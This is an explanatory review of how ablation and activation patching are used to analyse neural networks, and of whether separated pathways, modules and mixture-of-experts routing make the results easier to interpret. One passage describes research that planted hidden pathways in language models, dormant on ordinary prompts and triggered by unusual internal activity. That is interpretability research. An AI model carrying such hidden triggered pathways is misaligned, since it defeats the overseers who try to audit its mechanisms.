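# Do separated information pathways make neural networks easier to analyse by ablation and perturbation?

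## What ablation tests, and what counts as a separated pathway

Ablation, or lesioning, means removing part of a neural network, or replacing its output with an uninformative value, and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. An artificial neural network is made of many simple units joined by numerical weights, which are adjusted by training on examples. No one specifies what each unit is for, so researchers damage part of the network and see what stops working, much as neurologists learned about the brain from patients with injuries. Related tests swap activity between two inputs, or simulate an experiment on a real brain.

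Ablation and perturbation results are hard to interpret when every part of a network carries a mixture of information. Removing one unit may harm several abilities slightly, or harm none because other parts compensate. Some researchers therefore build or train networks with separated pathways, which are channels that only certain parts of the network can write to, read from or send information through. This can make ablation easier to interpret, but structure alone often fails to produce clean results. A network divided into two modules may still spread each task across both. Ablation may also have quite selective effects in an ordinary network with no built-in divisions.

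### Removing, replacing and patching

A language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". These prompts are an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). Suppose one component outputs 6 for any landmark in Rome and 2 for any landmark in Paris (the numbers are invented). Later components make "Rome" more likely when this output is above 4, "Paris" more likely when it is below 4, and the two equally likely at 4. Half the prompts are about each city, so the component's average output is 4.

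Later components need a number as input, so an experimenter who removes a component has to replace its output with another value. Common methods differ in which value they use.

| Test on "The Colosseum is in" | Value that replaces 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | a confident "Paris" |
| Mean ablation | 4 | "Rome" and "Paris" equally likely |
| Resample ablation (value from a random prompt) | 6 or 2 | "Rome" half the time |
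| Activation patching from "The Louvre is in" | 2 | "Paris" |

Zero ablation gives the oddest result. No prompt makes this component output 0, but the later components respond to that value as they would to a landmark very strongly associated with Paris. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the model process the input as though it were a different one, or puts the model into a state that no training input produced. In the toy model, zero ablation causes both kinds of damage, while mean ablation causes only deletion.

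Li and Janson measure the effect of ablating a component $A$ in a model $M$ as

$$\Delta = P(M^{\setminus A}) - P(M),$$

where $M^{\setminus A}$ is the ablated model and $P$ is the expected loss, a score that rises as predictions move away from those of the intact model. To isolate deletion they propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with whichever constant gives the lowest expected loss. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage, because a randomly drawn value does no better on average than the best single constant. Any damage beyond this minimum must come from spoofing.

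Li and Janson found that the excess was large in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They tested it on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of the effect of resampling and 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation. Most of the effect that the standard methods measured for a typical component was therefore harm from the replacement value, so a big drop in performance after an ablation is weak evidence that the component did something important.

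Activation patching asks a narrower question than plain ablation by replacing a component's activity with a deliberately chosen value. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal activity, runs it on a second prompt for comparison, and then repeats the second run with one component's activity overwritten by the saved value. The two prompts should differ in a single respect. If the second prompt is "The Colosseum is in", a patch from "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark, whereas a patch from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would trace the language. Plain ablation cannot make that distinction, because it disturbs the component regardless of which property of the sentence the component matters for.

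The direction of patching also affects what a test shows. Heimersheim and Nanda use the term noising for patching activity from an altered prompt into the normal run, which tests whether a component is necessary. Denoising patches activity from the normal run into the altered one, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If a result requires both of two components, denoising either one alone does nothing. If either component is enough, noising one alone does nothing, and self-repair (compensation by the rest of the network during the same run) creates this second situation. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, says that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere, but this inference is wrong when two components work jointly.

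A successful patch can mislead too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) documents that many kinds of intervention push activity outside the range a network normally produces, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested the harmful case by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, but unusual internal activity could activate them. Liu and Chen then used a method that learns the most effective direction to patch. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100% of the method's successes ran mainly through the planted pathways when these were of a kind visible in individual units. In those cases, the models gave the expected answer by a route they never used on natural text. How often this happens in unaltered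 models is less clear. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, Liu and Chen found signs of it in at most 0.8% of successful interventions, but their check misses pathways whose units all stay within their usual range.

An in silico perturbation is any simulated intervention on a computer model, including setting the landmark component to 0. The term matters mostly in neuroscience, where the model stands for a particular brain and the intervention for an experiment someone could perform on it. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) matched each model neuron to a recorded one. They silenced a model area by injecting simulated current into its inhibitory neurons, which mimics optogenetics, the control of living neurons with light. In their simple example of why this is useful, two brain areas, A and B, are always active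 together or quiet together. Silencing B can show whether it sends signals back to A, which recordings of the areas' overall activity cannot show.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The residual stream is the running sum at each token's position that every layer reads from and adds to. An attention head copies information between positions by scoring how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and bringing over a weighted mixture. A feed-forward block, or MLP, then transforms the numbers at each position separately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer as a graph whose nodes are heads and feed-forward blocks. An edge means that one component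 reads what another has written to the stream. A circuit is a subset of this graph that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour.

The shared stream explains much of the trouble with ablation. A component that is irrelevant to a task still adds to the stream, and later components have adapted to its usual contribution, so zeroing it can disrupt them. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero ablation is harsher than mean ablation, and reports that a circuit needed more components to keep its performance under zero ablation.

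Some transformers replace the single feed-forward block in a layer with several parallel ones, the experts. A router scores the experts for each token and passes the token to the few with the highest scores. In the notation of Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, the routed experts together add

$$y(t) = \sum_{e} p^{e}(t) \sum_{i} a_i^{e}(t)\, w_i^{e}$$

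for token $t$. Here $p^e$ is the router's weight on expert $e$ (zero if the router did not select it), $a_i^e$ is the activity of neuron $i$ inside that expert, and $w_i^e$ is the list of numbers that the neuron writes out. An experimenter can ablate an expert by forcing its router score to minus infinity. The router then fills the vacant place with the next-best expert, so the test measures how well a substitute copes rather than what happens with nothing there.

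### Ways to keep information apart

The most literal kind of separation is at the input. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built small networks from two modules and gave each module its own image of a handwritten digit, so information about the other image could reach a module only through the connections between the two. In a comparison version, both modules received both images.

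A designer can also separate the places to which components write. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split the residual stream in two. Attention heads add only to a token stream, and feed-forward blocks add only to a context stream. Yet the two streams are separate for writing and not for reading. The feed-forward blocks take the sum of both streams as input, and so does the calculation that decides where each attention head looks. Only the content that the heads copy comes from the token stream alone. Zeroing one stream therefore disturbs the components that write to the other, and the size of the disturbance again depends on the replacement. Zeroing the token stream raised the model's loss by 36%, while filling it with the representations of random tokens raised it by 28%. (The paper's text calls the random replacement the more damaging of the two, which its own figures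 contradict.)

Restricted mixing limits how information crosses between channels inside a layer. Kerce and Fox divide the stream into one channel per attention head and compare three main settings. Dense mixing lets every number in one channel influence every number in the others, as in a standard transformer. Independent mixing prevents any crossing. Kronecker mixing lets one channel add a scaled copy of itself to another, with a single scale for each pair of channels. For a model with 6 heads and 516 numbers per position, a dense mixing step has $516^2$, or 266,256, weights. The Kronecker step has $6^2 = 36$, few enough for a person to read as a table of which head feeds which.

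In a sparsely wired network, any pathways emerge from the connections that remain, with no boundaries set in advance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most weights to zero throughout training, leaving about one nonzero weight in a thousand in their sparsest models. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few places.

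Routing, as in mixture-of-experts models, sends different tokens through different weights, although all the experts in a layer read the same stream and write back to it. Designers usually adopt routing to save computation, and the mechanism doesn't require an expert to specialise in a subject that a person would recognise. Trainers can encourage that kind of specialisation by assigning roles during training. They decide, for example, that one module should handle social reasoning and another logic, and give each module matching examples.

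### Structural modularity and functional specialisation

All of these designs concern how the parts of a network are connected. Structural modularity is the degree to which connections are dense within groups of units and sparse between them, and researchers often summarise it in a single score, Q. Functional specialisation is the degree to which a group of units does a distinct job. Béna and Goodman draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor for the properties a functional module should have, including information encapsulation (the module has limited access to outside information) and separate modifiability (damage to one module leaves the others working). Ablation experiments test for separate modifiability. A designer can impose encapsulation directly, and the case for separated pathways rests on the hope that this will produce separate modifiability.

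Béna and Goodman found that their two modules specialised only weakly at levels of structural modularity that the field would consider high, and strongly only when very few connections joined them. A task that divides neatly may not be enough to produce specialisation either. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes networks trained to remember two independent items. The two groups of units took on different jobs only when training also penalised the information they shared. Without the penalty, units responded to a mixture of both items.

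Neurons can also specialise in ways that don't match the divisions the designer built into the network. Zhou and colleagues ranked the neurons inside the experts of six language models by how much they contributed on text from different domains, such as mathematics, medicine and code. The top 6.25% of neurons for two samples overlapped by 58 to 74% when the samples came from the same domain, and by 15 to 24% when they came from different domains. Some experts contain more of these neurons than others, but those experts serve several domains. Ablating a whole expert therefore removes neurons that serve different domains, even where the individual neurons are fairly specialised.

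### Five meanings of "easier to analyse"

The claim that separating pathways makes a network easier to analyse can mean at least five measurable things, and evidence for one does not support the others.

The weakest claim is that ablations have larger effects. Besides the problem of spoofing, removing almost any part of a network does some harm, so the effect has to be compared with that of removing the same number of parts at random. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, did this for Command A+, a large language model with 128 experts per layer. They blocked the 16 experts most associated with each of several languages and skills, and compared the rise in loss with the rise after blocking 16 experts at random. They counted an effect only if it exceeded the average of about ten random draws by two standard deviations. The experts associated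 with general reasoning failed this test. Blocking them raised the loss on general questions by 0.10 nats, below the threshold of 0.19. (A rise of one nat means that the model gives the correct text about 2.7 times less probability per token.) The random experts match the targeted ones in number but not in how heavily the model uses them, so heavily used experts could pass the test without being specialised.

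More selective effects are a better sign. Selectivity is how much an ablation harms the function attributed to the ablated part compared with other functions. Harm to other functions is called an off-target effect. The landmark component would be a poor candidate for a landmark module if blocking it also ruined the model's grammar, however large the damage. Salomone and colleagues required the worst off-target effect to be at most a third of the intended one. Blocking the Arabic experts met this requirement, raising the loss by 1.80 nats on Arabic and by 0.43, about a quarter as much, on English, the worst-affected other language. Blocking the Chinese experts raised the loss on Chinese by 0.63 nats, above the 0.42 threshold from the random comparison, so these experts do matter for Chinese. But they don't qualify as a Chinese module, because the loss on English rose by 0.37 nats, more than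 half as much.

Selective damage from ablation in a separated network is also weak evidence for the design unless a comparable standard network is less selective on the same test. Standard networks can be selective too. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ablated the 0.1% of neurons most important for a task in models with no modules designed for particular abilities. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average on other tasks from the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks from different domains.

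A more demanding standard requires researchers to predict effects in advance. Gao and colleagues worked out how one of their sparse models decides whether to close a nested list in computer code. The model detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text. Because the average shrinks as the text grows, they predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. They could not have predicted this from a list of important components alone.

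Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do a task with everything else mean-ablated. The circuits in their sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models of equal overall performance. One circuit, which matches a closing quotation mark to the opening one, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One component detects that a quotation has begun, another records whether the mark was single or double, and an attention head carries this information forward. Finding a small circuit does not rule out other correct ones. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task from five ordinary models and found that circuits with different connections did the same computation. Circuit size also depends on the kind of ablation, so sizes are only comparable between networks pruned in the same way.

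The last meaning is agreement with something known independently, either a mechanism that people built or the result of a real experiment. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hand-coded transformers to carry out six known procedures for one task, so they could check their method against a known answer. An older example shows why such a check is useful even when ablations look selective. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated a chip that ran three video games and disabled its transistors one at a time. Of these lesions, 1,565 had no effect and 1,560 stopped every game. Others stopped only one game, because only that game needed the simple operation, such as addition, that the missing transistor implemented. The usual reasoning would wrongly classify these transistors as specific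 to Donkey Kong or Space Invaders.

Perturbing a real brain provides an independent check on a model of it. Sourmpis and colleagues fitted two kinds of network to the same recordings, one generic and one with biological constraints on its wiring and neurons. On simulated circuits whose wiring they knew, the generic network matched normal activity slightly better. But when they silenced or stimulated an area, the generic network's predictions of how often the circuit would respond were off by an average of 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the constrained network.

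## Why separation should help in theory, and when it cannot

Removing the parts of a network one at a time fully reveals their effects only if the effect of removing two parts together is the sum of their separate effects. Otherwise the experimenter has to remove parts in combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional part. Separated pathways should help by making the effects of most combinations predictable.

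### Counting the experiments

A network with 12 parts has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ joint ablations, counting the intact network as the case in which nothing is removed. Suppose the parts form three groups of four, A, B and C, and the output after removing a set of parts $S$ is

$$f(S) = f_A(S_A) + f_B(S_B) + f_C(S_C),$$

where $S_A$ is the set of removed parts that belong to group A, and so on. An experimenter can then run the 16 combinations within each group while leaving the other groups alone, which takes $3 \times 2^4 = 48$ runs. (The intact network appears three times, so only 46 of the runs differ.) All the other results follow by addition.

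The formula assumes that the groups do not interact, so group A's contribution depends only on which parts of A are missing. It also assumes that the contributions add at the output. A designer can prevent interaction by cutting the connections between groups, but whether the contributions add depends on how the network combines its channels and on what the experimenter measures.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give an exact way to account for departures from additivity. Write $\delta_M$ for the change in output after removing the set $M$. The interaction between two parts is the joint effect beyond the separate ones:

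$$I_{uv} = \delta_{uv} - \delta_u - \delta_v.$$

For larger sets, the interaction is what remains after subtracting the terms for all smaller subsets, so every joint effect is a sum of terms over nonempty subsets, $\delta_M = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq M} I_T$. Twelve parts have 4,095 terms. If both assumptions hold, every term that spans two groups is zero, and 45 remain. Ablating one part at a time measures only 12 of those, so an ideally separated network can still contain 33 interactions that single ablations miss.

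Leakage between groups breaks the first assumption. If one part of A also feeds B, removing that part changes what B receives. In the worst case, the experimenter must treat A and B as a single group of eight, and the count rises from 48 to $2^8 + 2^4 = 272$. A weak leak produces small cross-group terms, which may be tolerable if the effects of interest are much larger.

A shared nonlinear readout breaks the second assumption, even with no leakage. Suppose three groups each send the number 1 to a readout, which outputs the amount by which their total exceeds 2, or 0 if it does not. The intact output is 1, and removing one or two groups reduces it to 0. The separate effects of removing two groups therefore add up to 2, but the effect of removing both together is 1. The effects would add up if we measured the total before the readout.

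Transformers have a readout of this sort. Before the model converts the residual stream into scores for the next token (logits), a normalisation step, LayerNorm, divides the stream by a number $S$ that grows with the stream's overall size. Removing a component tends to shrink the stream, and the smaller divisor then amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the resulting change in the correct token's logit:

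$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE.$$

Here $S'$ is the divisor after the ablation, and $DE$ is the component's direct effect, which is what it adds to the logit without help from later components. If the logit is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.2 and $S/S'$ is 1.02 (invented numbers), ablating the head changes the logit by $0.2 - 0.204 = -0.004$. The head therefore appears to contribute almost nothing, although no other component has changed its output. In Pythia-160M, an early small model, Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated one head on the tokens where it mattered most, and the divisor shrank on 91% of them. They roughly estimate that, across many layers, this amplification offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect.

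The choice of metric can create interactions too. Suppose three separate groups each add 1 to the lead of the right answer over the wrong one, and a fixed bias subtracts 1.5. The intact lead is 1.5. Removing one group reduces it to 0.5, so the answer is still right. Removing two reduces it to −0.5, so the answer is wrong. The removals therefore interact when measured by accuracy, even though their effects on the lead are additive.

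Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found strong interactions in an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks. In three sizes of the model, removing a single block lowered accuracy by only 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points on average, but removing all the blocks of one kind did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the single removals. The threshold in accuracy could account for part of that. To test this, Kousar and Zia applied scrambled changes of equal size to the same blocks, and the damage compounded far less under the same metric. Most of the interaction therefore came from what the blocks jointly computed. Pairs of neighbouring blocks were an exception, since scrambled changes reproduced most of their compounding when both blocks were scrambled in a matching way.

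### A function that hides both of its inputs

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, use a toy network that computes

$$d = a + b - ab.$$

They describe it as an approximation to exclusive or, which is true when exactly one input is true. On binary inputs, though, the formula gives inclusive or, because $d$ is also 1 when both inputs are 1. (Exclusive or would be $a + b - 2ab$.)

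When $a = b = 1$, the output $d$ is 1. Setting either $a$ or $b$ alone to zero leaves $d$ at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. The single effects are therefore zero, and the whole effect of setting both to zero is the interaction between $a$ and $b$.

This can be described as redundancy, since either input is enough, and it is also a case of cancelling paths. The network's middle neuron, $c$, computes the product $ab$ and subtracts it from the output. Input $a$ therefore reaches $d$ by a direct path, which adds 1, and by a path through $c$, which subtracts 1. Setting $a$ to zero removes both effects, so the output does not change. Cutting the paths separately reveals both effects, because the output falls to 0 without the direct path from $a$ and rises to 2 without the path from $a$ to $c$.

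Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every single-component measurement of the intact model. The same function illustrates this. With $a = 1$, input $b$ has an activity of 1, and neither changing it slightly nor removing it affects $d$. All three would also be true of a neuron with an activity of 1 that connects to nothing. The difference appears only after the experimenter removes $a$, because removing $b$ then changes the output from 1 to 0.

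Dividing the credit for $d = 1$ between the inputs is a separate problem. A Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages what a part adds over every order in which the parts could join an empty network. For part $j$ of $p$ parts,

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{1}{p}\binom{p-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[V(S \cup \{j\}) - V(S)\right],$$

where $V(S)$ is the output with only the parts in $S$ present. Input $a$ adds 1 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 1/2, and the same is true of $b$. The values always sum to the total, but they do not show redundancy. A part that adds 1/2 in every circumstance has the same value.

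*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the average with the minimum. The minimum is 0 for both $a$ and $b$, which correctly marks each as dispensable while the other is present, but does not mean that a researcher can discard both. The method also assumes that a part which adds nothing to some set of parts will add nothing to any larger set. Parts that only work together violate this assumption. If the output were $ab$, input $a$ would add nothing by itself and 1 once $b$ was present. Its minimum would be 0, even though removing it from the intact network would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Zheng and Raskutti prove that the assumption holds for network components under certain conditions on how the parts combine, but in their experiments they select input variables, not parts of networks.

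Liu and colleagues assign credit to whole paths. They raise the inputs together from a baseline of zero to their actual values and add up the influence that travels along each path on the way. When the inputs are a fraction $\alpha$ of the way there, a small increase in $a$ raises $c$ at the rate $\alpha b$, and $c$ lowers $d$ at the rate 1. The path from $a$ through $c$ therefore contributes

$$-\int_0^1 (\alpha b)\, a \, d\alpha = -\frac{ab}{2}.$$

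At $a = b = 1$, the possible measures of each path are as follows.

| Path | Path contribution | Effect of cutting only this path | Effect of restoring only this path | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a \to d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a \to c \to d$ | −1/2 | −1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| $b \to c \to d$ | −1/2 | −1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| $b \to d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Cutting the paths one at a time counts the product twice, and restoring them one at a time leaves it out. Path contributions always add up to the change in output. In this network they equal the Shapley values, but in other networks they may not.

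Separation would greatly reduce the computation needed for Shapley values. For one part among 12, the exact calculation covers $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ combinations of the other parts. If the parts form three additive groups of four, the other two groups don't affect what the part adds, so the $2^3 = 8$ combinations within its own group are enough. Liu and colleagues avoid enumeration in a different way, using a search that finds the strongest paths without listing the rest. In a 12-layer network with about $10^{28}$ paths, it found the top 100,000 in 11 minutes on a laptop.

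Their results suggest that cancellation is common. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, one neuron was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". It had 16,384 paths to that score, and the positive and negative paths were strong but nearly equal in total. In a model of the mouse retina with 16 simulated cell types in each of two layers, the strongest inhibitory paths ran through the same second-layer cell types as the strongest excitatory ones. Separation helps with cancellation if the opposing paths lie in different channels, because removing each channel then exposes its effect. In the retinal model, the strongest opposing paths share cell types, so removing one of those types would remove both excitation and inhibition.

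### Self-repair in language models

Large language models behave somewhat like the toy function. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named person played. They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer, and by how far that logit fell when they resample-ablated the layer using activity from 15 other prompts. They expected the fall under ablation to be larger than the direct effect, because ablation also disrupts later layers, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller.

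When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, later layers compensated. Attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The amount of compensation could also be predicted from the direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, which randomly disables units during training and so encourages backups, caused such compensation, but this model was trained without it.

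Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads, several model families and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the gap between the change in the logit and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

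The later measurements mostly use the two-name task on which Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small. In that model, three heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. Gong and colleagues report that the right name's lead over the wrong one is 2.57 logits, and that removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight other heads, already known as backups, compensate. Removing the backups along with the three main heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

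Gong and colleagues find such backups by comparing each head's ablation effect before and after removing the main heads. The computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates because the method doesn't test every combination. The comparison separated the eight backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. But the researcher must already know the main heads. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage when removed, the score fell to about 0.40.

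Compensation also varies with model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed name-copying heads from six Pythia models until each had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for the entire loss and ended slightly above its normal score. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 remained as harm. To find out why, they split the harm exactly:

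$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$D$ is the removed contribution and $H$ the harm at the output. $R$ is release, which happens when heads that normally suppress the chosen name suppress it less. $B$ is the net response of all other heads and feed-forward layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. The small model normally applied about 1.1 logits of suppression, so it had much more to release than the largest model, which applied 0.2.

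The largest model still had working backup heads. Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with a somewhat larger loss and held selected backup heads at their normal output. The harm at 12 billion parameters rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits, so the backup heads had been helping, even though the attention heads' net response had been only 0.07. The researchers suspect that opposing changes in other heads partly cancelled the help. These results come from one templated task, but size alone changed how much of the damage an ablation revealed, so a fair comparison between a separated network and a standard one should use models of similar size.

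Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything is being repaired. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They then moved those neurons in steps from their normal activity towards their activity on a matching statement with the opposite answer. Calling the normal setting $\lambda = 1$ and the full swap $\lambda = -1$, they found that a later component $r$ contributed approximately

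$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A component that switched on only when the main signal failed would give a flat line followed by a rise. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights, because they oppose the main signal in proportion to its strength. On this account, the opposition is always present, and an ablation only removes it. Neuron $c$ in the toy function works the same way, contributing $-ab$, which is linear in $a$, so removing $a$ also removes the subtraction.

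The evidence does not yet show that all self-repair works this way. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and chose components whose outputs favour or suppress words about truth. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues found that removing ten heads produced 0.97 logits of compensation, with 0.32 from suppression heads and 0.51 from the remaining components. The 0.51 suggests real backups but could include unidentified counterweights, since $B$ counts any change in the right direction. Normalisation's role is also unsettled. It explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest. However, the two groups disturbed their models differently, and swapping a neuron's value need not shrink the stream as removing a head does.

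### What separate channels can prevent

A later component can compensate for an ablation, either by switching on or by no longer subtracting from the output, only if the ablation changes its input. If the components in channel B receive no input that depends on channel A, ablating A does not change their output. Compensation can then come only from inside A or from where the channels meet. This is the best theoretical reason to expect clearer ablation results in a separated network.

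The separation has to cover indirect routes as well. Gupta and colleagues compared removing the name-copying heads entirely with removing their output only from the inputs of selected later heads. Full removal made the backup heads contribute more on average. Cutting the direct connection produced almost no increase, which suggests that the signal they respond to arrives through other components. A design that blocks direct connections between channels and leaves roundabout ones open could therefore leave self-repair largely intact. So could one that separates only where components write, like Kerce and Fox's two-stream transformer. (Training every layer to make its own prediction is another proposed remedy for self-repair, and it does not depend on separation.)

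Two channels can be redundant without communicating. If two sealed channels carry $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, and the readout computes $a + b - ab$, setting either value to 0 leaves the output at 1, even though neither channel responds to the loss of the other. Similarly, removing either channel leaves accuracy unchanged whenever each produces enough evidence for the right answer. Training does not generally discourage such duplication if both channels receive the information they need, and the experts in a mixture-of-experts model can overlap in this way too. Separate inputs give better protection against duplication. In Béna and Goodman's two-module networks, a module that never receives the other module's image, directly or through a connection, cannot hold a copy of what that image shows.

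Separation does make redundancy easier to find. Three channels can be ablated in only eight combinations, so an experimenter can test them all and see whether removing any two together does more damage than the two separate removals combined. Recording each channel's output during these tests narrows down the possible causes. If channel B's output changes when channel A is removed, either B is compensating or A's signal normally leaks into B. If B's output and the final answer both stay the same, either the two channels are redundant or the readout is making up for the loss.

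### Several explanations for one network

Suppose an experimenter could run every joint ablation. The results might still fit more than one account of how the network works. The toy function has an equivalent form:

$$a + b - ab = 1 - (1-a)(1-b).$$

The left side adds two signals and subtracts their overlap. The right side computes whether both signals are absent and negates the result. A network could implement either side, and an experimenter could not distinguish the two by manipulating only $a$ and $b$. They would have to intervene on the steps between the inputs and the output.

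Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed how severe the ambiguity can be even with full access to a network's interior. They trained a network small enough to check exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute exclusive or. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every test input with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to assign logic gates (such as "and" and "or") to the neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activity, or 45,543 in total.

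Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit did not produce a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms that compute exclusive or (XOR) from simpler gates, and searched for neurons that could stand for each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match counted only if swapping the neurons' activity between inputs changed the output exactly as swapping the corresponding step in the algorithm would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Sparsity did not single out one explanation either.

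They did not test separated networks, but two of their experiments bear on whether separation would help. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. That favours dividing a network into small channels, provided each channel has little spare capacity. They also trained networks on several logic gates at once, and the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four. They had expected sharing to force a network to use its neurons more efficiently. If so, giving each task its own channel with spare capacity could make the ambiguity worse.

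Forbidding connections rules out any circuit that would use them, but it does not reduce the ambiguity inside each channel. A network as small as the one Méloux and colleagues examined would fit inside almost any realistic channel. If three sealed channels each admitted 85 valid circuits, there would be $85^3 = 614{,}125$ combinations for the whole network. Separation would let a researcher describe these as three lists of 85, which is far more manageable, but it would not identify the right circuit in each list.

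Méloux and colleagues point out that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. The differences among the 75 copying circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted were mostly harmless. Connections that appeared only in circuits found with rare words also helped with common words. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

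A control experiment showed that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue: copy an answer from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and use a memorised one. In six of the trained models, ablations showed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the extracted circuits differed in function as well as in wiring. However, the test needs to keep only the connections that belong to the circuit. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, accuracy appeared up to 85 percentage points higher. A researcher who tests a separated pathway by keeping whole components could overrate it in the same way, because those components may also send information outside the pathway.

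## Small networks in which the wiring between two modules is varied

Béna and Goodman tested the link between wiring and specialisation by varying the number of connections between two modules, training each network from scratch, and measuring which module carried which information. The wiring ranged from a single connection in each direction to a dense network, used for comparison, in which every neuron connects to every other neuron.

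### A task that needs one shared bit

The modules are recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back onto one another at every time step. Each run lasts two to five steps. All the neurons within a module connect to one another, but only a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between modules exists in each direction. In the main experiment each module has 25 neurons, so $25^2 = 625$ connections are possible in each direction, and a single connection corresponds to $p = 1/625$.

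Each module receives an image of one handwritten digit. If the two digits are both odd or both even, the right answer is the first digit. Otherwise it is the second. The answer for 3 and 7 is therefore 3, and the answer for 3 and 8 is 8. (The paper's formula reverses the rule in its worked example, but the networks learned both versions together, so the slip is harmless.)

The modules can solve this task if each recognises its own digit and receives one bit from the other module, indicating whether the other digit is odd or even. Sending the digit's full identity would take $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. Béna and Goodman wanted to know whether training would lead to the one-bit solution when the wiring also allowed others.

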